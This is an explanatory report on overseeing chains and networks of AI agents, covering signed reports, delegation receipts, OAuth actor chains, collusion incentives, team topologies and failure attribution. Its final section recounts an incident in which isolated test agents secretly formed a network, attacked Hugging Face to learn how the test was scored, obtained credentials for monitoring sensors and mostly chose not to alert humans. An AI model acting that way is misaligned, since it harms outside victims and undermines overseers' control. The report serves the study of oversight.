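To sign a report, B's software uses a secret key to compute a number from the text. Anyone with B's public key can check that the number matches the text. If somebody changes the score from 0.87 to 0.97 in transit, the check fails. If the check passes, A knows that the text is unaltered and came from whoever holds B's secret key. B also can't easily deny having signed it later.

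The signature does not show that the score is right. B might have compared every warning with the original, run a spelling checker, or made up the score, and the signature would be valid in each case. The signature also does not show that the report is complete. B could sign an accurate statement about chapters 6 to 9 and leave out chapter 10.

Tomašev and colleagues ask that, when a task ends, B give A the full chain of attestations, not just a summary. A examines a signed attestation from C to confirm that B checked C's work. But C's signature shows only that C made a statement. A would learn more from the translated text and the results of B's tests, such as a list of the warnings B compared. A could then repeat a few of the comparisons, or check a zero-knowledge proof if C can supply one.

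A certifier could test B's monitoring by planting mistakes in translated chapters and counting how many B reports. If B reported 95 of 100 planted mistakes, its true rate for mistakes of that kind would probably lie between about 89% and 98%. The result would be less reliable if B later changed its model or instructions, or could recognise the test. The certifier would also need to plant the kinds of mistake that matter to A, because a monitor that finds missing paragraphs may still overlook a missing "not".

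### How failures disappear along a chain

Longer chains give a failure more chances to go unreported. Suppose the intermediary nearest the work notices a failure with probability 0.9, and each intermediary, including that one, passes the news on with probability 0.95. If these events are independent, the probability that the news reaches A through *n* intermediaries is

*P*(*n*) = 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ

A can also inspect some of the lowest-level work itself. If it picks a random tenth and notices failures there with probability 0.9, it finds any given failure with probability 0.09. It then misses a failure only if both the reports and its own inspection miss it, so its chance of learning about the failure is

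1 − (1 − *P*(*n*)) × (1 − 0.09)

| Intermediaries | Reports only | Reports and a random tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.855 | 0.868 |
| Two | 0.812 | 0.829 |
| Five | 0.696 | 0.724 |

With two intermediaries, inspecting a tenth of the work adds less than two percentage points. A would have to inspect about a quarter of the work to do as well as with one intermediary and no inspection. With five intermediaries, it would have to inspect about 58%.

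Inspection is more useful for measuring how much the reports leave out. Suppose A receives 10,000 translated pages over a year through two intermediaries, and 500 of them contain a serious mistake. A inspects 1,000 pages and finds about 45 serious mistakes, about eight of which are missing from the reports. This suggests the chain fails to report almost a fifth of serious mistakes, and A can use that estimate to choose a different supplier or a shorter chain.

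The independence assumption can fail if A and the lowest intermediary use the same model, because they may overlook the same mistakes. In the extreme case where A can notice only what that intermediary noticed, inspecting a tenth raises the probability from 0.812 to only about 0.821. Dependence can also help, because if both intermediaries leave out the same minor failures, the second omits nothing further and the probability stays at 0.855.

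The calculation treats a failure as either reported or not, but a report can also lose detail as agents pass it along. If B scores its own chapters 0.97 and C's chapters 0.87, and reports only the average, A sees 0.92. None of these scores shows whether the mistakes are in the safety warnings.

Instructions can also get lost as they pass down a chain. A may have told B to use the wording of an industry standard for every warning, and B may have told C only to translate clearly. B can truthfully report that C did what B asked. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small mismatches of this kind spread along a chain when each agent carries out any request that doesn't break a firm rule. A should therefore ask to see B's instructions to C as well as B's report.

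Passing every original report up the chain would avoid the averaging but give A a lot to read. If B used three subcontractors and each of them used three more, A would receive 12 attestations, or 39 with one more level. Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that oversight fails when chains become too complex for users to follow. Software can check 39 signatures quickly, but somebody still has to decide which reports deserve attention.

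### Delegation receipts

A delegation receipt records what an agent is allowed to do, whereas a signed report describes what it has done. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a format for these receipts. The user signs a receipt before the agent starts, and each agent that passes work on issues the next agent a receipt with narrower permissions.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Nelson announced it on an IETF mailing list in May as an *Individual Submission* (2026), meaning that it comes from one person and not from an IETF working group. Version 10, dated 13 June and due to expire on 15 December, still appeared to be the latest in early October. Nelson's organisation, Authproof,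 offers a hosted service based on the protocol and so has an interest in its success. The software is an alpha prototype that passes 1,305 of its own tests, but it still simulates the hardware check that should confirm which model is running.

In the translation example, the three receipts might contain the following:

| Field | A's receipt | B's receipt | C's receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Read the manual and glossary; write to the translation folder and the website | Read the manual and glossary; write to the translation folder | Read chapters 6 to 10 and the glossary; write those chapters to the translation folder |
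| Denied actions | Delete any file | Delete any file | Delete any file; read customer lists |
| Time window | Monday to Friday | Monday to Thursday | Tuesday to Wednesday |
| Parent receipt | None | A's | B's |
| Signed by | An employee of the publisher | A | B |

A receipt also contains the signer's public key, a fingerprint of the operator's instructions to the agent, and a list of prohibitions that the operator cannot lift. Optional fields can tie the receipt to a particular model or set of tools. Scope fields must list operations and resources rather than describe them in ordinary sentences, because software can't reliably decide whether a phrase such as "manage email" covers a particular action.

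In Nelson's signing procedure, the operator shows the user the instructions, permissions, prohibitions and time window, and the user reviews and signs them. The signed receipt goes to a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The agent may begin only after the log returns a timestamp and proof of entry. If the operator later rewrites the instructions, their fingerprint no longer matches the receipt.

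Authority can only shrink as it passes down the chain. C can have only permissions that B has, and not all of them. Everything B's receipt denies must also be denied to C, and C's time window must lie within B's. The user doesn't sign the receipts for B and C, because the user has already authorised A to delegate.

Before each action, a verifier checks that nobody has revoked the receipt, that the signature is valid and that the time window is open. It then checks that the receipt allows the action, that no prohibition covers it, and that the operator's instructions still match their fingerprint. Depending on the optional fields, it may also check the model, the tools or the source of the instruction. For a re-delegated task, it compares the receipt with its parent receipt. If any check fails, the verifier blocks the action, and the log records the refusal too. If C tried to read chapter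 3, the verifier would refuse and A could later find the attempt in the log.

The draft doesn't fully enforce its own narrowing rule. When C acts, the verifier compares C's receipt with B's, but it doesn't compare B's with A's. A dishonest B could write itself a second receipt that allows reading the publisher's contracts, and derive a receipt for C from it. The second receipt would fail if B used it, because A's receipt doesn't cover contracts. But B doesn't have to use it, and C's receipt passes because it is narrower than B's second receipt. A verifier could close this gap by comparing every receipt in the chain with its parent, up to the one the employee signed.

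Two other rules need work. Nelson's recommended limit should allow three hand-offs between agents, and the rule for checking receipts does, but the rule for issuing them allows only two. The draft also requires the verifier to reject a receipt that has already appeared in the same session. Since the agent needs a check before every action, this rule, read literally, would block its second action.

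Even a flawless version would reveal little about the quality of C's work. C could leave the "not" out of a warning in chapter 7 without exceeding its permissions. Nelson acknowledges a related gap between the scope a user authorises and what the user intends, such as when someone allows an agent to write to a calendar without meaning to let it delete every event.

The log gives A some evidence that doesn't depend on B's summary. In Nelson's design, the acting agent signs an entry for each action, with the receipt that authorised it, the type of action, its destination and a fingerprint of the content. A could use these entries to see when C wrote chapter 7, much as delegation identifiers in a gateway's log connect actions to a task. But C signs its own entries, so a dishonest C could still leave something out. A shared log would also reveal that B uses a subcontractor, which B may want to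 hide.

### Tokens that name earlier agents

Many online services already control access with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets software act for a user without knowing the user's password. The software presents an access token, which states what it may do. An extension called token exchange lets an agent trade its token for a new one when the work passes to another agent. The new token can name the agent that now holds it in a field called "act" (for "actor"), and can nest the earlier agents inside that field. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this nesting can represent a chain of delegation from A to B to C.

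If agent A delegates to agent B, and B delegates to agent C, C's token has C's name outermost, B's inside that and A's innermost. A service that receives the token may use only the outermost name to decide whether to grant access. The product documentation *Delegation & Agent Chains* explains that the inner names are for audits, such as finding out which agent ordered a destructive action.

This history helps A only if it is reliable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that token exchange has no common rules for extending, disclosing or validating the path. A service can read that B came before C, but McGuinness notes that the service has no independently signed evidence of the earlier steps. The names also don't show what each agent had permission to do or how well it did its work.

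Several proposals try to fill these gaps:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, would add a signed receipt at every step, recording which token issuer added each agent to the chain.
- Prasad and colleagues define six ways of recording a chain. Some disclose the whole path and others only part of it, which could suit a company that wants to hide its suppliers.
- Liu and colleagues want every step to preserve the user's original authorisation while restricting what the next agent may do.

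All three are Internet-Drafts from 2026, so their details may change.

South, Marro and colleagues had already proposed extending OAuth to agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). In their design, one token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records the authority the user has delegated. A service can then check who an agent is acting for and within what limits. They also suggest translating permissions from ordinary language into rules that software can enforce and people can audit. Nelson's receipts need the same translation because their permission fields don't allow ordinary language.

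Nelson's proposal differs from the OAuth approaches mainly in whom the service has to trust. With OAuth, a server issues the tokens, and Nelson objects that the operator controls the grant that is supposed to represent the user's wishes. A receipt signed with the user's own key removes that dependence on the operator, but the user then has to protect the key and read what they sign. Busy users may approve receipts as readily as they approve an agent's permission requests. Signed OAuth chains are probably enough for a company whose agents all work under its own login system. Receipts are more useful when the user doesn't trust the company that runs the agent.

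### Why B might not report a failure

None of these mechanisms gives B a reason to look for failures and report them. Because B is liable for C's work, it has good reason to check the chapters before delivering them. But if B finds a mistake after delivery, the same liability gives it a reason to keep quiet.

The economics paper *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1997) compares a principal who monitors a worker with one who pays a supervisor to do it. Only the person responsible for monitoring knows whether it happens, and the principal can't make a binding promise to monitor. A principal who expects the worker to do well has little to gain from checking, and a worker who realises this has less reason to work hard. Strausz shows that the principal can benefit from delegating the monitoring, because a contract can give the supervisor a stronger incentive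 to check than the principal has.

A could apply this by paying B €20 for every proven mistake it finds in C's chapters. The bonus has little effect if C almost never makes mistakes, so A might also plant a few to keep B looking. B must not be able to create mistakes itself, for example by giving C a faulty glossary.

The assumption that others can't observe the monitoring fits software agents well. A usually can't tell whether B read a chapter or only signed a statement about it, unless B's checks leave a record that B can't alter. The assumption that A can't commit to monitoring is less convincing, because the publisher can program A to inspect a random tenth of the pages every time, however good the previous results were. This weakens one reason for delegating the monitoring, although A may still need B because A has no access to C.

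Pay also works differently, because the €20 goes to the company that runs B. The company could respond by giving B better instructions or more time to check. The theory therefore applies more to the companies behind the agents than to the agents.

A supervisor may also side with the worker. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models a supervisor who sometimes obtains evidence about the worker that the principal doesn't have. The supervisor can hide the evidence but can't forge it, and the worker may pay to keep it hidden. To prevent this, the principal has to make reporting at least as attractive as the bribe, which makes supervision less valuable than it would be with an honest supervisor.

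Suppose C would lose a €500 fee if A learned of a serious mistake. C could offer B up to €500 to hide it. A could pay B more than €500 for reporting such a mistake, or fine B for hiding one. If A inspects a random tenth of the work and notices 90% of the mistakes in it, A catches a hidden mistake with probability 0.09. The fine would then have to exceed about €5,560 to outweigh the bribe, assuming B's operator cares only about the average financial result. If A inspected half of the work, a fine of just over €1,110 would be enough. Random inspection therefore deters B from hiding mistakes, as well as catching a few directly.

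Tirole's assumption that the supervisor can't forge evidence often fails for agents, because B can write a better quality score. It is closer to true if A asks for evidence that B can't easily invent, such as C's original output or test results signed by a service outside B's control. A would then mainly have to worry about missing evidence, which is easier to notice when reports are numbered.

Agents may also produce the effects of collusion without a bribe. If the same company runs B and C, it gains nothing by exposing C's failures. If B and C use the same model, B may approve C's mistakes because it doesn't recognise them. An authorisation draft at the IETF forbids whoever starts an action from approving it, but this doesn't help if the two roles belong to separate agents with the same owner or the same blind spots.

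An independent inspector could avoid several of these problems. The inspector would choose a random tenth of C's pages, so that B couldn't select the best ones, and B would give access to them. The inspector would then report the mistakes to A without naming C, so A would learn how reliable B's reports are and B could keep its supplier secret. This is worth arranging for safety warnings or a long series of manuals, but for one short brochure it would be easier to forbid re-delegation or have someone read the result.

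With signed reports, A monitors C transitively, through messages that B sends directly to A. These reports can give outcome-level information, such as a final score, or process-level information, such as test results and resource use during the work. C remains a black box to A, even if B can read C's reasoning. A receives neither full disclosure of the work nor cryptographic proof of it, because the signature protects only the report.

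## How the shape of an agent network affects checking: a controlled comparison

Agents that share a task may work in a chain, work separately, report to a coordinator or write to one another. The pattern affects how many exchanges there are to watch and whether anyone can notice a mistake.

### Four ways to arrange ten agents

Suppose the publisher in the earlier example uses ten agents to translate a long machine manual. With independent workers, each agent translates its own chapters and sends them to a program that joins them. The publisher can check each chapter as it arrives, and if one agent fails, only that agent's chapters are missing. But no agent sees another's work, so nobody will notice if two chapters use different words for the same valve unless the publisher adds a step that compares the chapters.

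With a central coordinator, one of the ten agents gives chapters to the other nine and receives the results. It sees every chapter, so it is well placed to compare terms and catch mistakes before they reach the finished manual. The coordinator can reassign a chapter if a translator fails, but the work stops if the coordinator itself fails. If it hands out a faulty glossary, all nine translators may repeat the errors, and they may also hesitate to object. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation for a gap in rank or skill that makes people communicate badly, and they expect agents that tend to follow instructions to have a similar problem.

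When all ten agents are peers, any of them can write to any other. They can review each other's chapters, and if one fails, the rest can carry on. But a wrong term can spread from agent to agent until they all agree on it. Because no single agent necessarily sees every message, the publisher needs a record of the messages to find out where the term came from.

A mixed network has a coordinator but also lets some workers write to one another. The work can continue for a while if the coordinator fails. The coordinator sees the results but may miss what two translators have agreed between themselves.

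A network of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links to watch if one agent coordinates the others, and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 if every pair communicates.

| Agents | Links with a coordinator | Links among peers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 45 |
| 100 | 99 | 4,950 |

Going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies the number of links by 11 if one agent coordinates the rest, and by 110 if every agent communicates with every other. Networks that combine the two arrangements fall in between. For example, 10 agents have 14 links if one coordinates the rest and five pairs of the others also communicate directly. Independent workers have one link each, to the program that collects their results.

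A gateway could record the messages from all 45 links in one place, so each link wouldn't need its own monitor, but a person or program would still have to read the messages.

### A comparison of 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with teams in all four shapes, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested 260 configurations, each a combination of model, arrangement and benchmark. Four benchmarks had all nine models (180 configurations), and two had only eight because Anthropic had withdrawn a model (80 configurations).

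All the arrangements had the same instructions and tools. Teams normally had three workers. A program joined the independent workers' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The coordinator directed its workers for up to five rounds, and the peers debated for three. To keep computation equal, each agent in a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

The arrangements may not have used equal amounts of computation. The paper gives an average budget of 4,800 tokens per attempt for every arrangement. But it also reports that single agents and teams with a coordinator succeeded about equally often, and that single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The teams would have to have used about three times as many tokens for both results to hold.

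The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much higher or lower each team's was, relative to that rate.

| Task | Single agent | Independent workers | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |
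| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | not given |

The mixture did about as well as the coordinator on financial analysis (+73%) and was the least bad team at planning (−39%).

Teams did well on the finance questions because these can be split into separate parts. One agent can study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. The steps of the planning tasks, however, have to be done in order. To make a stone wall in the game Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, though each lookup takes almost no effort, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

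Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding. The results for software repair and command-line tasks are less certain than the rest, because each combination of model and arrangement covered only 20 tasks, so its figure could be off by about 20 percentage points either way.

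### Errors with and without a coordinator

The paper reports that, compared with a single agent, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with independent workers, 7.8 among peers, 5.1 in the mixture and 4.4 with a coordinator. These factors estimate how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination, based on the text the agents produced. They don't mean that independent workers failed 17 times as often as a single agent. The definition is also puzzling for independent workers, since they don't coordinate and the paper records no coordination failures for them.

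A simpler measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

*A* = (1 − *P*ₜₑₐₘ) / (1 − *P*ₛᵢₙ₉ₗₑ)

Here *P* is the success rate. According to the paper's summary figures, independent workers succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so *A* is 0.630 / 0.534, or about 1.18. Teams with a coordinator succeeded 46.3% of the time, so their *A* is about 1.01. Independent workers failed about 18% more often than a single agent, while teams with a coordinator failed about as often as one. Kim and colleagues put this measure at about 1.1 to 1.3. The larger amplification factors also did not significantly predict success once the analysis controlled for other features of coordination, such as efficiency.

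Breaking the errors down by type shows more clearly what a coordinator might catch. Agents failed to use facts established earlier at a rate of 24.1% with independent workers, 11.2% among peers and 8.3% with a coordinator. Contradictions fell from 16.8% with independent workers to 9.1% with a coordinator, while numerical errors fell less, from 23.2% to 18.3%. The mixture had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for the coordinator.

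These results fit the idea that a coordinator helps by comparing the workers' results before combining them. But the coordinator also divided the task and directed the work, and the experiment does not separate these effects. The independent workers were also at a disadvantage because the program that joined their outputs never compared them. A delegator could easily add that comparison.

Kim and colleagues measured how well the teams did their tasks, and nobody outside the teams monitored them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a coordinator noticed a mistake, or whether a delegator could have found it in the records. It also doesn't test agents that try to hide their actions. On the planning tasks, teams with a coordinator succeeded half as often as a single agent, which is a reason not to add a coordinator only to improve oversight. A single agent watched by a separate monitor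 is probably better for such tasks.

The ranking of the shapes may also change with newer models. In a further test on web research, independent workers did 22% worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2, but 11% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 6% better with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Kim and colleagues had fitted a formula that correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they held back to test it. It predicted that the mixture would do best with all three newer models, but a coordinator or peers did best each time.

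### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When a team fails, the delegator needs to know which agent to correct or replace. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that an ordinary program can stop with an error message at the point of failure, whereas an agent may fail silently. An early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can find such a decision. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause. Three experts applied this rule to 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. This took them about 84 hours, nearly half an hour per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their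 answers.

GPT-4o then looked for the same mistakes in three ways. It read the whole record at once, read it step by step until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly halved the record, keeping the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once worked best for finding the responsible agent, with an accuracy of 53.5%, but it found the right step less often than random guessing would have. Reading step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%.

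Accuracy also fell as records became longer. In records of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. They were more useful across many failures, and in the one system with enough cases to compare, each correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A delegator could use the methods to decide which agent to improve, even if it can't trust their verdict on any particular run.

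Part of the difficulty was that the records contained the agents' outputs but not the instructions and messages they had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that, without this information, developers could not reliably determine the cause in at least 21% of the 184 cases. The researchers built a new test from 220 failures with complete records and let one method rerun the system from a suspicious step to see what changed.

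| Test and evidence | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, outputs only (best result for each) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Complete records helped more than reruns did. The method in the last three rows was also given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy with complete records was 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

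The two tests also assign blame differently, so their results are not directly comparable. Suppose a translator uses the wrong term at step 5, and a coordinator whose job is to check terms approves it at step 7. Zhang and colleagues' rule attributes the failure to the translator, while Chen and colleagues' rule attributes it to the coordinator, because the mistake was still recoverable until the check failed. The publisher would want to know about both errors. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for this by accepting more than one perspective on a failure's cause.

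*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) improves on the original results by following how errors spread between steps. It reports the best accuracy at finding the step responsible for a failure in both parts of Zhang and colleagues' test, but every method it compared was still much worse at finding the step than at finding the responsible agent.

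A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's designers inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so they knew the cause of each failure. But inserted errors can be easier to recognise than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can reveal the answer. On another benchmark, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall because it did better on inserted errors, although it did worse on natural ones.

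*CatchBench* (2026) points out that attribution on Who&When Pro starts from a run that has already failed, so none of these accuracy figures measures how well a monitor would notice a failure in time to stop it.

The tests also weren't designed to show whether some network shapes make blame easier to assign. Chen and colleagues found the right agent in 67.1% of failures by teams assembled for each task, 67.0% of those by a team with fixed roles, and 63.6% of those by a single coding agent divided into components. This suggests that a complete record matters more than the network's shape, though three systems are too few to settle the question.

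### How many agents one supervisor can oversee

A coordinator can check only so much work. In management research, the span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to coordinating agents and to people who oversee agents. They give no number because they expect it to depend on the task, the workers' reliability, and how much the delegator will pay for accuracy.

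If the coordinator needs three minutes to check a page and each translator finishes a page every half hour, the coordinator can keep up with ten translators. With 20, it has to skip half the pages or let them pile up. If the coordinator is software, several copies can share the checking, but then no single copy sees the whole manual.

Experiments on team size give only indirect guidance. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the total number of turns that a team of *n* agents takes:

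*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents and about seven for one, but the figure for ten is extrapolated from smaller teams. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams that built applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Neither result shows how many agents a coordinator can check carefully.

A larger network can add layers. With a span of ten, 100 translators need ten coordinators and one agent above the coordinators, which makes 110 links. But every layer is another point where a report of a failure can get lost, as in a chain of signed reports.

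### A coordinator or a market

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a central coordinator that can see every task can cancel and reassign work quickly, but the whole network depends on it, and it becomes a bottleneck as the network grows. For large networks, they prefer a market in which agents bid for tasks. If the winner fails to deliver, the task is auctioned again, and the agent that failed may have to pay any difference in price.

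Each buyer in such a market watches its own supplier, so nobody has to monitor the whole market, but buyers may miss a pattern of failures. If ten publishers each receive one bad chapter from the same translation agent, each may take it for an isolated mistake. A shared record of past work would help, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks. They suggest adding signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. They also warn that failures become more correlated when delegators choose from too narrow a range of agents. For example, if every publisher hires the agent with the best record, a fault in that agent can spoil all their manuals.

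Within one company, it makes sense to separate monitoring from coordinating. A monitor could receive a copy of every message without directing the work. If the monitor failed, the agents could finish their routine tasks and pause before any step they couldn't undo. But the monitor would have access to everyone's data, so companies that trade with one another would be less likely to accept it. They would have to rely more on signed reports and checks at each handover.

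The network's shape directly determines only one of the five dimensions, topology, but it affects others. A coordinator makes process-level monitoring easier and privacy harder to protect, because the intermediate work passes through one place. The shape doesn't determine whether the delegator can read an agent's reasoning. The table below assumes that the agents keep to the shape somebody chose for them, although agents can also form networks that nobody planned.

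| Shape | Monitoring it makes feasible | Where a check fits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent workers | Outcome-level checks of each result | Where the results come together | Conflicts between results, if nobody compares them |
| Central coordinator | Process-level monitoring of all workers, with transitive reports to the delegator | At the coordinator, with spot checks of its own work | The coordinator's own mistakes |
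| Communicating peers | Review by other agents and process-level monitoring of a shared message record | In the channel that carries the messages | Mistakes that all the agents have come to share |
| Mixture | Monitoring through the coordinator, plus a record of messages between workers | At the coordinator and in the workers' channel | What workers settle between themselves outside the record |
| Market | One-link monitoring of each supplier, plus its track record | At each handover | Patterns across many buyers |

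## The July 2026 incident in which isolated agents formed a network

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a given weakness in a program. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) derives these figures from the agents' messages and records.

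The agents also passed tasks to one another. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often divided the work further. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this one. OpenAI had delegated work to every agent, but it had not ordered these tasks and did not know about them. It had planned for no links between agents, but 1,200 agents that can all write to one another have about 719,000 links.

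The test's scoring program could not reveal the network because it checked only the final answer. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They could have passed by submitting these answers, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check their method.

### The warnings, from May to July

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates of the main warnings and the company's responses:

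| Date | Who or what noticed | Level | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team, which saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Individual agents | The news did not reach the leaders who handled the July alerts |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool | Infrastructure | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and a message board, but let the test continue |
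| 5 July | Monitoring systems, after heavy agent activity had knocked out a shared service | Infrastructure | Staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which announced a break-in | Outside victim | The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security monitoring tool | Infrastructure | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |
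| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators, who found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Infrastructure and outside victim | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

Hugging Face had shut the agents out on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to them. During those six days, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it. OpenAI had the agents' records but learned of the attack only from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, and did not yet know its own agents were involved. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had discovered.

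The agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems, and their activity there, not the attack on Hugging Face, set off the alert on 19 July. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the attack only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server.

The response also has to be fast. On 19 July, the agents gained access to credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors less than three hours after the alert, while the tests were still running. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool meant to expose it.

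Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that it is still reviewing how it handled them. It also says the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

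This answer explains the delay but also supports the criticism. One team had seen the board in use in late May, and other staff had identified it on 27 June. OpenAI had detected the problem twice, but the news was lost between people, as a report can be lost along a chain of agents. However, the staff on duty in June had a harmless explanation at hand, because a test of hacking skills produces activity that looks like hacking.

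### What a single run doesn't show

OpenAI already had a monitor that read the reasoning of its coding agents, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that such monitoring did not cover all training and testing with tools. The ExploitGym agents had no such monitor, so the alerts in June and July came from infrastructure.

Reading the runs one at a time would probably have caught a lot, because the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Even a poor monitor might have noticed the network early, because so many agents joined it. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. A monitor with only a 5% chance of noticing each of them would have had about a 93% chance of raising at least one alert, assuming the chances were independent. The real probability could be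 lower, because agents running on the same model may all write in a way the monitor overlooks.

A single alert would not have shown how large the network was or what it was doing. A reviewer who opened one record might see an agent leave a note in a shared service and easily mistake it for a minor oddity. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own task so that others could learn from what happened. On its own, such a run looks like an ordinary failure, and a reviewer could see its purpose only by also reading the messages that asked for it. Work also continued after individual agents had finished. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, and the newer agent became the board's leading coordinator.

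Infrastructure monitoring has the opposite weakness, because it shows the combined effect of many agents but not their reasons. On 5 July, it led staff to a compromised service, which they repaired, but the agents were communicating again a day after the tests resumed.

A monitor could combine the two kinds of evidence by grouping runs by the services they use. If many supposedly unrelated runs write to the same place and read what the others have written, somebody should review them together. Delegation identifiers like those a gateway adds would help trace each action to a run. They would not show that an agent was acting on another agent's request, because each action would carry the identifier of the agent's own test.

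Agents in a network can also watch one another, but in this incident that did not help OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 trajectories and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to report. OpenAI could make reporting easier by giving agents a channel for it, though nobody has tested whether these agents would have used one.

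The agents did check one another for their own purposes. One of them vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought the email would manipulate a real person. After some messages appeared under the wrong name, at least 19 agents began signing theirs, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. As with signed reports in a delegation chain, a signature could show which agent had sent an instruction, but not that the agent had authority to give it. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

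### How outsiders reconstructed the incident

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Both organizations study the risks of AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. By the end they had about 1,300 trajectories, including the agents' reasoning, and an archive of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

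Their findings depended heavily on which records they received. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 trajectories selected by searching for signs of the break-in. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board, contained just over 90%.

To test how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for another six. They conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, although a sample of 100 can't rule out a figure slightly below 95%. A delegator who receives a selection of records can use the same check if they have a second source, such as the message archive.

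Wijk and colleagues had more material than anyone could read in six days, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI. They describe the agents as often unreliable. One overlooked a large part of the data when it made a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. The figure of 700 attackers comes from an AI classifier, so it is best read as an estimate.

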